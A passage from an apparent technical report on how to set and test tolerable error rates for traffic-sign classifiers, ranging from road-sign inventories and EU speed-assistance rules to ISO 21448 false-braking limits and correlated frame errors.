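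Performance also varied widely between categories. The network made no errors on 108 of the 200 categories, but it missed two of the six train-crossing signs and three of the eleven roadworks signs. These samples are very small, and most of the missed signs were small in the image. A survey vehicle often photographs a sign again from closer up, so the finished inventory could still include a sign that the network missed at first.

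The company took its photographs in daylight and avoided rain, snow and fog. A road authority can do the same, but a car has to read signs in whatever weather it is driven in. An error rate from such photographs is therefore reasonable evidence of how well the component would work for an inventory, but weak evidence of how well it would work in a car. Whether a 3% error rate is low enough even for an inventory depends on costs, which a detection test does not measure. If each error costs €20, 3,000 errors cost €60,000, which may be much less than the cost of a survey by hand.

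A recent benchmark suggests that an authority should be careful with error rates measured on roads other than its own. For *WHU-Infra3D*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected panoramic photographs and laser scans along 53.8 km of road in Wuhan, Shanghai and Nanjing, and labelled ten kinds of roadside object. They measured detection by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all score thresholds and has a maximum of 1. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

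For traffic signs, their best detector reached 0.890 after training on images from all three cities. They then trained it on two cities and tested it on the third. They also ran a complete inventory process on the third city. This process merged several views of each object and worked out its position. In that test, a sign counted as correct only if the process identified it and placed it within a metre of its true position.

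| City not used in training | Average precision for signs in images | Precision for physical signs | Recall for physical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 0.760 | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| Shanghai | 0.644 | 85.4% | 91.6% |
| Nanjing | 0.530 | 64.3% | 78.5% |

In Nanjing, more than a third of the reported signs were wrong by this standard, and more than a fifth of the real ones were missing. Some of the drop may be unrelated to local sign designs, because Liu and colleagues surveyed each city in a different year with different equipment, and they mention motion blur and heavy occlusion in the Nanjing images. But a road authority would face the same mix of problems, and its own audit would reflect all of them. Scores were lower in Shanghai than in Wuhan for single images but higher for physical signs, so image scores are a poor guide to the quality of the finished list.

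Finding a sign is easier than judging its condition. For the Utah Department of Transportation, Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati (2026), in *Benchmarking Computer Vision-Based Approaches to Derive Engineering-Oriented Condition from Existing UDOT Assets*, trained two detection programs, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, to recognise defects in signs along highways. They report the results as F1 scores. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

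F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the invented test, stop signs have a precision of 62.5% and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 score of 70%.

Both programs scored 75% for fading on the validation images, but the researchers also used those images to tune the programs, so the scores on separate test images are a fairer measure.

| Defect | YOLO11 | RT-DETR |
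|---|---|---|
| Fading | 67% | 50% |
| Peeling of the sign face | 68% | 68% |
| Missing letters or symbols | 20% | 24% |
| Broken sign | Found 0 of 3 | Found 0 of 3 |

Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati point out that three broken signs are too few to support any conclusion. They attribute the weak results more to the data than to the programs. Some defects were rare, peeling often looked like missing letters, and the labels depended on a single set of visual judgements.

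YOLO11 detected faded signs with a precision of 64% and a recall of 70%. The precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because faded signs are rarer on the road than in the study's images. Over 90% of the signs in Utah's survey data are in good condition. If the test images contained two sound signs for every faded one, about the ratio in the original training images, YOLO11 would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound signs. At that rate, in a network of 100,000 signs with 5,000 faded ones, it would flag 3,500 faded signs and about 18,700 sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be right.

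That could still be useful, because staff would find 70% of the faded signs by looking at 22,200 photographs instead of 100,000. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati recommend their programs for a similar use, as a decision aid for coarse screening. The programs found only 17% and 33% of the signs with missing letters, too few for screening to replace inspection.

### When an inventory affects safety

An inventory is no longer low-stakes when someone relies on it instead of checking the road. Suppose a lorry knocks down a stop sign. On the next survey drive, the classifier misidentifies a nearby red advertisement as the sign, and the software confirms the old entry, so nobody sends a crew to replace the sign. Drivers on the side road may then enter the junction without stopping.

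If the classifier had made the opposite error and reported a standing sign as missing, a crew would have made an unnecessary trip, found the sign and corrected the list. A false report that the sign is present gives nobody a reason to check, so the error can last until somebody complains or has a crash.

Tabernik and Skočaj expect automation to improve safety because authorities would detect damaged or missing signs sooner. This is plausible if the automated survey supplements existing inspections. If an authority cuts those inspections because it has the survey, the inventory becomes a safety measure, and the authority has to ask how many missing stop signs would go unnoticed and for how long.

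In principle, the cost formula can handle this. If a false stop-sign entry costs €10,000 on average, reviewing an entry for €1 is worthwhile even if only one in 10,000 is wrong, so staff should review them all. But injuries are hard to express as a maintenance cost, and the estimate of L could be off by a factor of a hundred. The authority should probably set a direct limit on how long a stop, give-way or level-crossing sign may be missing without anyone noticing, and keep inspecting those signs on the road. It can still apply the cost test to less critical signs, such as parking signs. The distinction matters even more if vehicles later use the inventory as map data.

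### EU rules for speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is mandatory in all cars first registered in the EU from July 7, 2024 (Schwarzer, *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*). The technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 6, 2022.

An ISA system determines the current speed limit and displays it. It must also either warn a driver who exceeds the limit or try to keep the car at or below it. The regulation calls the limit that the system determines the "perceived speed limit", to distinguish it from the legal limit. The system can work out the perceived limit from road signs, map data or signals from the infrastructure, so a sign classifier may be only one of its inputs.

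The system must recognise numerical speed-limit signs and determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes them. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 56 metres in that time. *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System* (Yan, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) tested one car on the road against the regulation. The car complied, but recognised signs later at higher speeds.

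This duty is limited to signs that have a standard design, size and position and no significant damage. The regulation gives fading, bending and vandalism as examples of damage. A driver may well encounter several signs outside these limits on one journey. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of an owner's manual, warns drivers about dirty, bent and partly hidden signs, signs between the main road and an exit, and signs attached to another vehicle.

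Manufacturers also have a general duty to design the system "to avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", but no maximum error rate is specified. Approval depends on the share of the distance travelled on which the system has the correct speed limit, according to *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026).

Several rules help the driver judge when to trust the display. If the system has no perceived limit in specified circumstances, it must make this clear, and any assumed limit must appear with a prominent question mark. A warning light must come on if something blocks the sensor, although temporary causes such as sun glare are exempt. None of these signals helps if the classifier confidently reads a 30 sign as 80, because the system then has a perceived limit and no detectable failure.

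Drivers can switch off the whole system, or switch off only the warning or speed control and keep the display. The system comes back on each time they start the car. Drivers can also override a limit while the system is on, and the European Commission requires manufacturers to report how much of the driving is done with a limit overridden.

### How often cars show the right limit

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that rates vehicles for insurers, made the newest independent measurements. It drove three cars on real roads and measured accuracy over distance and at each change of speed limit. Awan gives the results for the best and the worst car.

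| Measure | Worst car | Best car |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance with the right limit | 91.3% | 98.39% |
| Share of limit changes with the right limit | 74.3% | 90.3% |

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the worst car as an MG ZS.

The two measures differ so much because wrong limits usually last only a short distance. On a hypothetical 100 km route with 20 changes of limit, the worst car's figures would mean about five wrong changes and 8.7 km with the wrong limit on display, an average of about 1.7 km per error. A long motorway stretch with one correctly displayed limit raises the share of distance driven with the correct limit on display, even if the car then gets every change in the next town wrong.

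Accuracy where the limit changes is much more informative for a driver who wants to know the limit in that town. It is also more relevant to safety, because short zones with low limits are often where people walk and cycle. Thatcham Research argues convincingly that regulators should measure it. But even this measure counts all changes equally, although reading 60 as 70 on an empty road is less dangerous than reading 30 as 80 outside a school.

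Both figures describe cars that combine cameras with position data, not a sign classifier alone. An error could come from an outdated map, and a good map could hide a classifier error. A classifier that is right on 95% of sign images could therefore be part of a system that does better or worse than the tested cars. Three cars driven in one country are also a small sample.

In the United States, IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) is still a draft. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates vehicle safety for consumers, says in its truck protocol that its speed-assistance test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence of the required effectiveness. A good rating in such a test should therefore not replace a measured error rate.

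All three cars in the British test sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, such as 5 or 100 mph. Thatcham Research recommends filtering them out, which should be easy because software can compare each reading with a list of legal limits. Such a filter improves the display without changing the classifier, but it cannot catch a plausible error, such as showing 60 instead of 30.

### Whether an override justifies tolerating errors

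The case for tolerating these errors is that the driver is responsible for the speed, can see the road and can ignore the display. Someone who switches the system off is no worse off than the driver of an older car. The European Commission argues similarly in the recitals of the regulation that the requirements should not demand more than an average driver's ability to interpret speed-limit information, because the system only has to assist. This reasoning seems largely right about direct harm from the display, and it supports rating a wrong number there as controllable in general.

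However, a driver can correct a wrong speed limit on the display only if they know the right one. The display is most useful when the driver has missed a sign, but then they have nothing to check it against.

Suppose a driver passes 100 changes of speed limit and overlooks 10 of the signs. The display is wrong at 10% of the changes, about as often as in the best car, and its errors are independent of the driver's. It then usefully shows the right limit at nine of the ten changes the driver missed, but it is also wrong at nine of the 90 the driver noticed, so when the two disagree, the display is right only half the time. With the error rate of the worst car, it would be right in about seven disagreements and wrong in about 23. A driver who learns this from experience has good reason to ignore the display, even when it is right.

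The car and the driver may also make the same error. A branch can hide a sign from both, and then the driver can't correct the display. Map data could help because it doesn't depend on seeing the sign.

The direction of the error also matters. If the perceived limit is too low, the car warns a driver who is not speeding, and the driver notices. If it is too high, the car fails to give a warning that it should have given. As with the stop sign that exists only in the inventory, the more dangerous error is the one that gives nobody a reason to check. Drivers are therefore likely to complain mostly about false warnings, and a manufacturer that relies on their complaints could overlook the missing ones.

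Some evidence suggests that inaccuracy puts drivers off. Thatcham Research considers the worst car's accuracy too low for most drivers to accept, and even the best car's too low for widespread acceptance. It says that drivers lose confidence and turn ISA off, although Awan gives no figure for how many do. In a British study summarised in the Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes*, many of the drivers interviewed were positive about ISA. They wanted the system to detect limits accurately as well as have an override, so they apparently did not see the override as a substitute for accuracy.

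According to Schwarzer, a Tesla driver only has to tap the speed-limit symbol to switch the system off, and some other cars have a similar shortcut. The system comes back on with every start, so an annoyed driver has to switch it off on every trip, which may become a habit.

The evidence on distraction is thinner. A draft of the regulation edited by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) gives distraction and overload from false warnings as a reason for ambitious requirements. The concern is reasonable, since a driver who looks down to see why the car is beeping is not looking at the road, but the draft recital offers no measurements. Distraction would weaken the case for tolerating errors more than annoyance does, because a distracted driver could be worse off than one without ISA.

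Annoyance mainly reduces the benefit, because annoyed drivers may turn the system off. If a system is right at 90% of speed limit changes and drivers leave it on for 90% of them, it shows the right limit at about 81% of changes. If it is right at 74% and drivers leave it on for only half, it shows the right limit at 37%. The shares of use are invented, but they illustrate how a moderate difference in accuracy could become a large difference in benefit.

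Data on how drivers actually use ISA should exist, because the European Commission requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers have it switched on, how much they override the speed limit the system perceives, and how long they wait on average before switching it off. Manufacturers must report the first figure separately for each type of warning and for speed control. Approval authorities had to pass the combined data to the Commission by July 7, 2024, and then at least every six months for two years.

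These reports could show whether drivers tolerate some kinds of feedback better than others, but not why a driver overrode a limit. The driver may have been correcting an error or may just have wanted to go faster. The regulation restricts what the system may record about individual speeding incidents, so the two would be hard to tell apart afterwards. Researchers would need to compare the displayed limit with the true one during test drives and note what the driver did at each error.

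The argument that drivers can override errors is weakest when the car acts on the speed limit by itself. Awan reports that a wrong limit can cause unwanted harsh braking or acceleration if the system is linked to adaptive cruise control, which regulates the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver can still press the accelerator when the car brakes for a limit that does not exist, but by then the car has already slowed down, and the driver behind cannot override its braking.

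## Deriving a tolerable error rate for a function that brakes the car

Drivers may have too little time to correct the classifier's errors in a braking function, so the developer has to limit how often those errors make the car brake wrongly or fail to brake.

The developer first sets an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle and converts it into a tolerable rate of wrong or missing braking. The developer then uses that rate to derive a performance target that limits the classifier's errors.

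### How much risk counts as reasonable

Safety engineers commonly use four principles to set an acceptance criterion.

| Principle | A new system is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good" | Its overall risk is not significantly higher than that of comparable existing systems |
| Positive risk balance | It prevents more harm than it causes, compared with driving without it |
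| ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable" | Reducing the risk further would take an unreasonable effort for the benefit |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | It adds only a small amount to the lowest natural death rate of any age group |

MEM is the only one of the four with a numerical limit. By convention, the lowest natural death rate is 2 in 10,000 per year, and a technical system may add at most 1 in 100,000 per year.

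The principles can lead to different conclusions about the same product. Suppose an existing emergency braking system prevents 17 collisions with obstacles ahead in every 10 million km and causes 2 collisions from behind. A more sensitive successor prevents 19 and causes 6. The successor has a positive risk balance because it prevents 13 more collisions than it causes, but it fails under GAMAB because the existing system prevents 15 more than it causes. If a software change for a few euros per car could halve the false alarms, neither system would satisfy ALARP until the manufacturer made that change.

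MEM and a comparison with human drivers can give different tolerable rates. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) say in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that an automated vehicle would need fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour to match the average driver in Germany. At that rate, somebody who drives 300 hours a year would have 0.003 accidents a year. That rate meets the MEM limit only if fewer than one accident in 300 kills that person. Popov and colleagues expect the real target to be stricter, because automated vehicles will have to outperform good drivers, not just average ones.

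The principles also differ in how they treat the people who bear the risk. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448:2022, describes GAMAB as a principle for the overall risk, so a developer may release a system that increases the risk from one hazard if reductions elsewhere make up for it. Emergency braking mainly benefits people in the car and in front of it, but the added risk falls partly on people behind, who never chose the system. Because an overall balance doesn't protect them, it seems fairer to require a good overall balance and also set a separate limit on collisions from behind.

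### A limit on false alarms

ISO works through such a limit for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in an annex to the 2019 document. The annex was never binding, and the 2022 edition has replaced the document. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary, the current edition still has developers evaluate each hazard and then set acceptance criteria. Their example of a criterion is a maximum crash rate for each severity class. In the 2019 text, a validation target was an example of an acceptance criterion, but the two terms now have separate meanings.

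In the example, the AEB brakes when an object is sufficiently likely to exist, a collision with it is sufficiently likely, and the time left before the collision is short enough. The system works between 5 and 80 km/h. It brakes at up to 0.9 g (about 8.8 m/s²) and may reduce the speed by no more than 50 km/h.

#### The 340 ms limit

The safety goal is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 ms. ISO attributes this goal to the hazard analysis without showing a calculation, but the brake data make the value plausible. Deceleration builds up by at most 15 m/s² per second, so after 340 ms it is no more than 5.1 m/s², and the car has lost about 3 km/h. Full braking would take almost 600 ms to build up, so a false alarm that ends within 340 ms is more of a jolt than an emergency stop.

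#### The car-following simulation

In the simulation, two cars drive along a straight road at the same speed, and the one in front brakes for no reason. Each run draws the gap between the cars and the reaction time of the driver behind from known probability distributions. Over many runs, the simulation records the share that end in a collision, P, for each starting speed and each range of speed difference at impact.

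In a simplified calculation, the driver behind brakes exactly as hard as the car in front but starts later, so the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time. A full activation reduces speed by 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so with a reaction time of 1.5 s the gap shrinks by 20.8 m. At 80 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind has a gap of 22.2 m and just avoids the collision. With a reaction time of 1.7 s, the same driver would need 23.6 m and would hit the car. After a 340 ms activation, the gap shrinks by only about 1.3 m with a reaction time of 1.5 s.

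#### The traffic statistics

ISO takes the existing rate of rear-end collisions as the rate that the public accepts. National statistics supply three figures: the number of cars N, the average distance K that each car covers in a year, and the number A of rear-end collisions per year in a given range of speed limits. The average distance between collisions is then:

D = N × K / A

A coefficient C adds a margin, for example because some of the recorded collisions followed justified braking. With C as a factor of at least 1, the minimum distance between false activations is:

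F = P × C × N × K / A

The formula includes P because only some false activations end in a collision. The smaller that share, the more false activations the developer can tolerate.

Suppose a country has 10 million cars that each cover 12,500 km a year, and 25,000 rear-end collisions a year, or one per 5 million km. If 10% of false activations end in a collision and C is 1, the function may brake falsely once per 500,000 km. An average driver would experience a false activation about once in 40 years.

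The result depends directly on P. If the true collision share is 20%, the function may brake falsely only once per million km. P also has to cover the same kinds of collisions as the accident statistics. Some accident databases contain only collisions with injuries, while the simulation also counts light bumps, so a developer who combines the two without adjustment gets a stricter limit than necessary. Recording the speed difference at impact lets the developer leave out simulated collisions too light to appear in the database.

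#### What the limit leaves open

With C at 1, the calculation seems too generous. ISO's stated aim is that the user of a car with AEB should face no higher risk of a rear-end collision than the user of a car without it. But if all 10 million cars had a false activation every 500,000 km, there would be 250,000 false activations and 25,000 additional collisions a year. The total would be double the existing 25,000, minus any that AEB prevented. With C at 10, the additional collisions would fall to 2,500. The choice of C therefore matters at least as much as the traffic data, and the developer has to justify it.

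A low average can also hide a fault that affects a few drivers repeatedly. ISO gives the example of a structure that always makes the AEB brake excessively, and says such systematic behaviour can be unacceptable even if the event is very rare across the fleet. This is a serious concern for a learned classifier because it will probably make the same mistake each time it sees the same scene. A driver whose commute passes under an overhead sign that the classifier misreads could experience hundreds of false activations a year, even if the fleet average stayed below the limit.

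### Missed obstacles and the trade-off with false alarms

The annex covers only false alarms and assumes that AEB cannot make other kinds of accident more likely. That assumption holds for missed obstacles only if drivers don't come to rely on the function, and it doesn't apply if the car drives itself.

Missed obstacles therefore need their own limit. The developer can't minimise both errors independently, because both depend on the same thresholds. Raising the certainty required before the AEB brakes reduces false activations but causes it to miss more real obstacles. In the invented figures below, 20 collisions with obstacles ahead would occur in every 10 million km without AEB, and 10% of false activations end in a collision from behind.

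| Certainty required | False activations | Collisions from behind | Obstacles missed | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

One false activation per 500,000 km is 20 per 10 million km, so the medium setting just meets the limit. The low setting exceeds the limit three times over but leads to fewer total collisions than the high setting, which meets it easily. A developer who considered only false activations could choose the high setting and lose much of the safety benefit.

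Severity can change the ranking again. The car hits a missed obstacle without braking, while the driver behind a falsely braking car has usually begun to brake before the impact. If a collision with a missed obstacle does three times as much harm as a rear-end collision, the totals become 9 for the low setting, 11 for the medium one and 24.5 for the high one. The low setting is then the best overall, but it still puts the most risk on the people in the vehicles behind. The developer has to accept that or find a design that reduces one error without increasing the other.

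### From false braking to wrong readings

Suppose the braking function stops the car at stop signs and relies on the traffic-sign classifier to find them. If the car passes two signs per kilometre and the classifier classifies 95% of them correctly, it misreads one sign every 10 km. That is 50,000 times the tolerable rate of one false activation per 500,000 km.

Most of those errors wouldn't make the car brake, though. In the invented test on 1,000 images, the classifier misclassified 24 other signs as stop signs. At two signs per kilometre, 1,000 signs correspond to 500 km, so the car would detect a false stop sign about every 21 km. If it braked for each one, the rate of false braking would still be 24,000 times too high. To meet the limit, the classifier could report a false stop sign for only one in a million signs. The allowed rate would have to be even lower in practice, because false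 activations with other causes count towards the same limit, and because the test left out objects that merely look like signs.

A car can collect several readings before it acts. At 30 frames a second, it collects about ten frames in 340 ms. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of frames, the probability that it is wrong on all ten is 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent and 10⁻² if they are fully correlated.

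Between these extremes, the result depends on how likely an error is to persist from one frame to the next. All the figures below are for a car driving at 50 km/h with a classifier that is wrong on 1% of frames, assuming that the probability of an error on one frame depends only on whether the previous frame was wrong.

| Probability that a wrong frame follows a wrong frame | Probability that ten given frames are all wrong | Average distance between runs of at least ten wrong frames |
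|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10⁻²⁰ | Practically never |
| 17% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | About 470,000 km |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47 km |
| 90% | 0.4% | 1.2 km |

Frame accuracy is 99% in every row. To keep such runs about 500,000 km apart, the classifier would have to classify the next frame correctly after about 83% of its errors. This seems unlikely, because the sign looks almost the same a thirtieth of a second later. A performance target for a braking function therefore has to limit runs of errors, or the share of whole approaches that go wrong.

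### Working back from a collision to missed frames

The developer still needs to know which runs of errors are dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), starts with the collision and works back through the software to the detector.

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car drives at 54 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m behind the vehicle. If braking is interrupted, the car has to brake harder afterwards, at up to 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima add interruptions in braking to a model of this scenario and calculate the shortest total interruption that leads to each impact speed. They then use accident statistics to convert impact speeds into the severity classes of ISO 26262.

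| Total interruption of braking | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | – |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0, no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3, survival uncertain |

An interruption of just under two seconds is harmless here, but one less than two seconds longer could kill somebody. The severity classes apply to front-seat occupants wearing seat belts. The same impact speeds would be much more dangerous for a pedestrian.

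The next step is to find every pattern of errors that could interrupt braking for that long. In the system Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyze, the software stops braking whenever the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports no vehicle ahead. The tracker drops a vehicle only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. The approach lasts up to 15 s, or 150 frames at ten frames a second. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that fewer than 19 misses during the approach cannot cause a collision, and fewer than 35 cannot cause one of severity S3.

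These limits are conservative because they count every miss, including isolated ones that the tracker would bridge. A detector that misses 10% of frames independently would reach 19 misses in about one approach in six. But if the tracker drops a vehicle only after nine misses in a row, the same detector would cause a drop in less than one approach in a million. A developer who used only the count might therefore reject an adequate detector. The count is still useful as a first check, because a detector that stays within the limits needs no further analysis for this scenario.

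The method relies on models of the braking software and the tracker, which engineers can describe exactly, unlike a neural network. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore take the analysis only as far as the detector's output and use tests to estimate how often the dangerous patterns occur there. They also assume that the car measures its distance and speed perfectly and reacts without delay, so a real car would have less time to spare.

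### Adding up driving conditions

How often the dangerous patterns occur depends on weather, light, traffic and the objects themselves. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give a formula that connects these conditions to the crash rate. For each scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, they multiply three quantities:

crash probability = exposure to the scenario × probability of a dangerous error pattern in it × probability that the pattern ends in a crash

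They add up the results for all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios the analysis missed. As a possible basis for this allowance, they cite a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% would be a reasonable starting point only if automated cars crashed in the same situations as human drivers.

The middle quantity is itself a sum. For each condition that affects perception, the developer multiplies how common the condition is by the probability of the dangerous pattern in that condition. The same arithmetic works for single errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of frames in 95% of driving and on 4% of frames in the other 5%, when it rains heavily:

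0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.095% + 0.2% = 0.295%

Two thirds of the errors occur in rain, although only a twentieth of the driving does. Halving the error rate in rain would reduce the overall rate to 0.195%, while halving it in all other conditions would reduce the overall rate only to about 0.25%. If wrong braking is also twice as likely to end in a collision on a wet road, rain accounts for about four fifths of the risk.

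#### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues apply the formula to a lidar detector, which finds objects by laser scanning. The automated car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case, a 0.48 s interruption in braking is enough to cause a crash, which is five frames at ten frames a second. The tracker keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. For a crash to happen, the detector must therefore miss the car in at least 14 of the up to 55 frames of the approach.

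The error rate includes only errors that matter in this scenario. A frame counts as correct if the detector finds the car directly ahead, even if it misses everything else. The tests covered normal scenes and crowded scenes, which contain more than ten objects within 40 m.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
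| Upper bound on that share after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on the probability of at least 14 misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Contribution to the combined bound | 11% | 89% |

Crowded scenes dominate the result even though they made up only 3.5% of the data and the detector performed slightly better in them. With only 67 crowded test frames, the true miss rate in these scenes could be much higher than the measured 4.5%. The calculation treats this lack of evidence as poor performance. This is reasonable for a safety argument, but the difference matters to a developer, because in this case more test frames might help more than a better detector.

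The combined bound is about one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 m, a stopped car at each one, and a crash whenever the pattern occurs, which gives at most one crash per 5,000 km. This is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, not a prediction. No manufacturer could accept such a crash rate, but the figure illustrates the formula and is little evidence of how safe the detector is.

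The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed one in 1,000 stopped cars throughout, the probability of the dangerous pattern would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate calculation for unusual cars. More generally, they let the developer choose, for each condition, how to calculate the probability of a pattern from the rate of single misses. Errors from rain may be close to independent, while errors from a reflective surface will probably last as long as the surface is in view.

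#### How long a hazard stays overlooked

Popov and colleagues model time explicitly. In their model, a car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at or between intersections, whether it is driving fast or slowly, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. When a hazard appears, the car detects it in time, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can cause an accident or resolve itself, for example because the car ahead speeds up again. For fast driving between intersections, the model assumes that an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 s on average before it causes an accident or is detected.

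In their traffic data, a need to brake arose about 171 times per hour during fast driving between intersections. To meet the target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour in this state, a car could have only one accident in about 17 million such situations. Most of these situations are routine, and a driver or an automated car that notices them late can often still brake in time. A detection rate of 99% or even 99.99% therefore means little until the developer knows how often the car depends on detection and how long the misses last.

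### A limit per image, with an example from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from an accepted risk and derives a requirement for a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs on airport taxiways. The system warns the pilots if their aircraft approaches such a sign.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Aviation guidance ties the tolerable failure rate to severity. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign themselves, so it may occur once per 1,000 flight hours.
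2. An analysis of how the parts of the system can fail gives the sign detector a share of this limit. After an adjustment for the length of a flight and the number of signs, the detector may miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The detector processes 12 images during the time available for a warning. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them.
4. If the errors are independent, the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

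At a miss rate of 10%, the system would fail to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate. A network that finds only 90% of signs in single images can therefore be good enough.

The requirement of 10% per image depends entirely on errors in successive images being independent. If the network misses the same 10% of signs in all 12 images, the system fails at 10% of signs, 500 times the limit, although the network still meets its requirement. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirements as long as the developer doesn't use it to verify them.

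The argument works only if the developer also tests the limit of 2 in 10,000 directly, on real sequences of images. Pai keeps that limit as a separate requirement. The limit per image is then a useful training goal, but meeting it proves very little about safety. Testing whole sequences takes much more data because the developer needs many separate approaches, not just many images.

Pai also assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, and he admits that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic. For a braking function, this omission would be serious. If the network also reported a sign in 10% of images that show none, again independently, the system would confirm a false sign in about 1 in 1,850 sets of 12 images. Requiring 8 detections instead of 6 would reduce this rate to about 1 in 290,000, but the system would then miss about 1 real sign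 in 230, over 20 times the limit. A car maker using this method would need to set limits for both missed and false signs before choosing the number of detections.

The aviation guidance also supplies a number for each severity class, while the automotive standards leave the developer to choose a principle and find the traffic data.

### Weighting errors by severity

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) point out in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter, while mistaking a person for a pole can be critical. The direction of the error also matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. They propose grouping objects by how traffic law requires a driver to behave towards them, and then by how likely and how harmful a collision would be. Two objects that call for the same behaviour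 can then share a category, even if they look very different.

A developer can weight each kind of confusion the sign classifier makes by its expected harm. Suppose a false stop sign has a weight of 10, a missed stop sign 5 because the driver will often stop anyway, and all other confusions 0 because they don't affect the brakes. A second, hypothetical classifier makes more errors on the same 1,000 images, but fewer dangerous ones.

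| | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False stop signs | 24 | 4 |
| Missed stop signs | 10 | 12 |
| Other confusions | 16 | 44 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Weighted errors | 290 | 100 |

The second classifier is less accurate but causes about a third as much expected harm as the first. The ranking could easily reverse for the speed-limit display, because confusing one speed limit with another would have a high weight there and a false stop sign would have almost none.

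The weights should come from the same analysis as the limits, based on how often the confusion makes the car brake or fail to brake, how often that ends in a collision, and how severe the collision is. If a developer guesses them, the weighted score looks more precise than it is. A single score can also improve even when one type of error gets worse. The second classifier misses two more stop signs than the original, so it could exceed the limit on missed signs even if its score is better. Weighted errors are useful for comparing versions of a classifier during training, but each dangerous error needs its own limit.

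## Testing whether the error rate is met

In the example, the braking function may brake falsely no more than once per 500,000 km, a limit that comes from rear-end collision statistics. To check this, a developer following ISO 21448 searches for triggering conditions, tests the hazardous scenarios this reveals, and then estimates the risk from scenarios that nobody has found.

### Searching for triggering conditions

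*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes searches by experts from searches in large amounts of recorded driving. Experts can apply HAZOP guide words to each sensor. For a camera, "more light" might lead them to low sun behind a sign.

Experts can easily overlook combinations of conditions. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) proposes listing them systematically. It names 22 factors that can degrade a camera image, such as a scratched lens, vibration or low light, and gives each factor two or three states. Combining factors only within each of five groups produces 252 combinations in total, but also combining them across groups, such as a scratched lens with low light, would produce about 80 million. The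 paper leaves the choice of which to test first to future work.

Some combinations involve both standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense. The crack falls under ISO 26262 and the moisture under ISO 21448, so separate analyses could both miss the problem.

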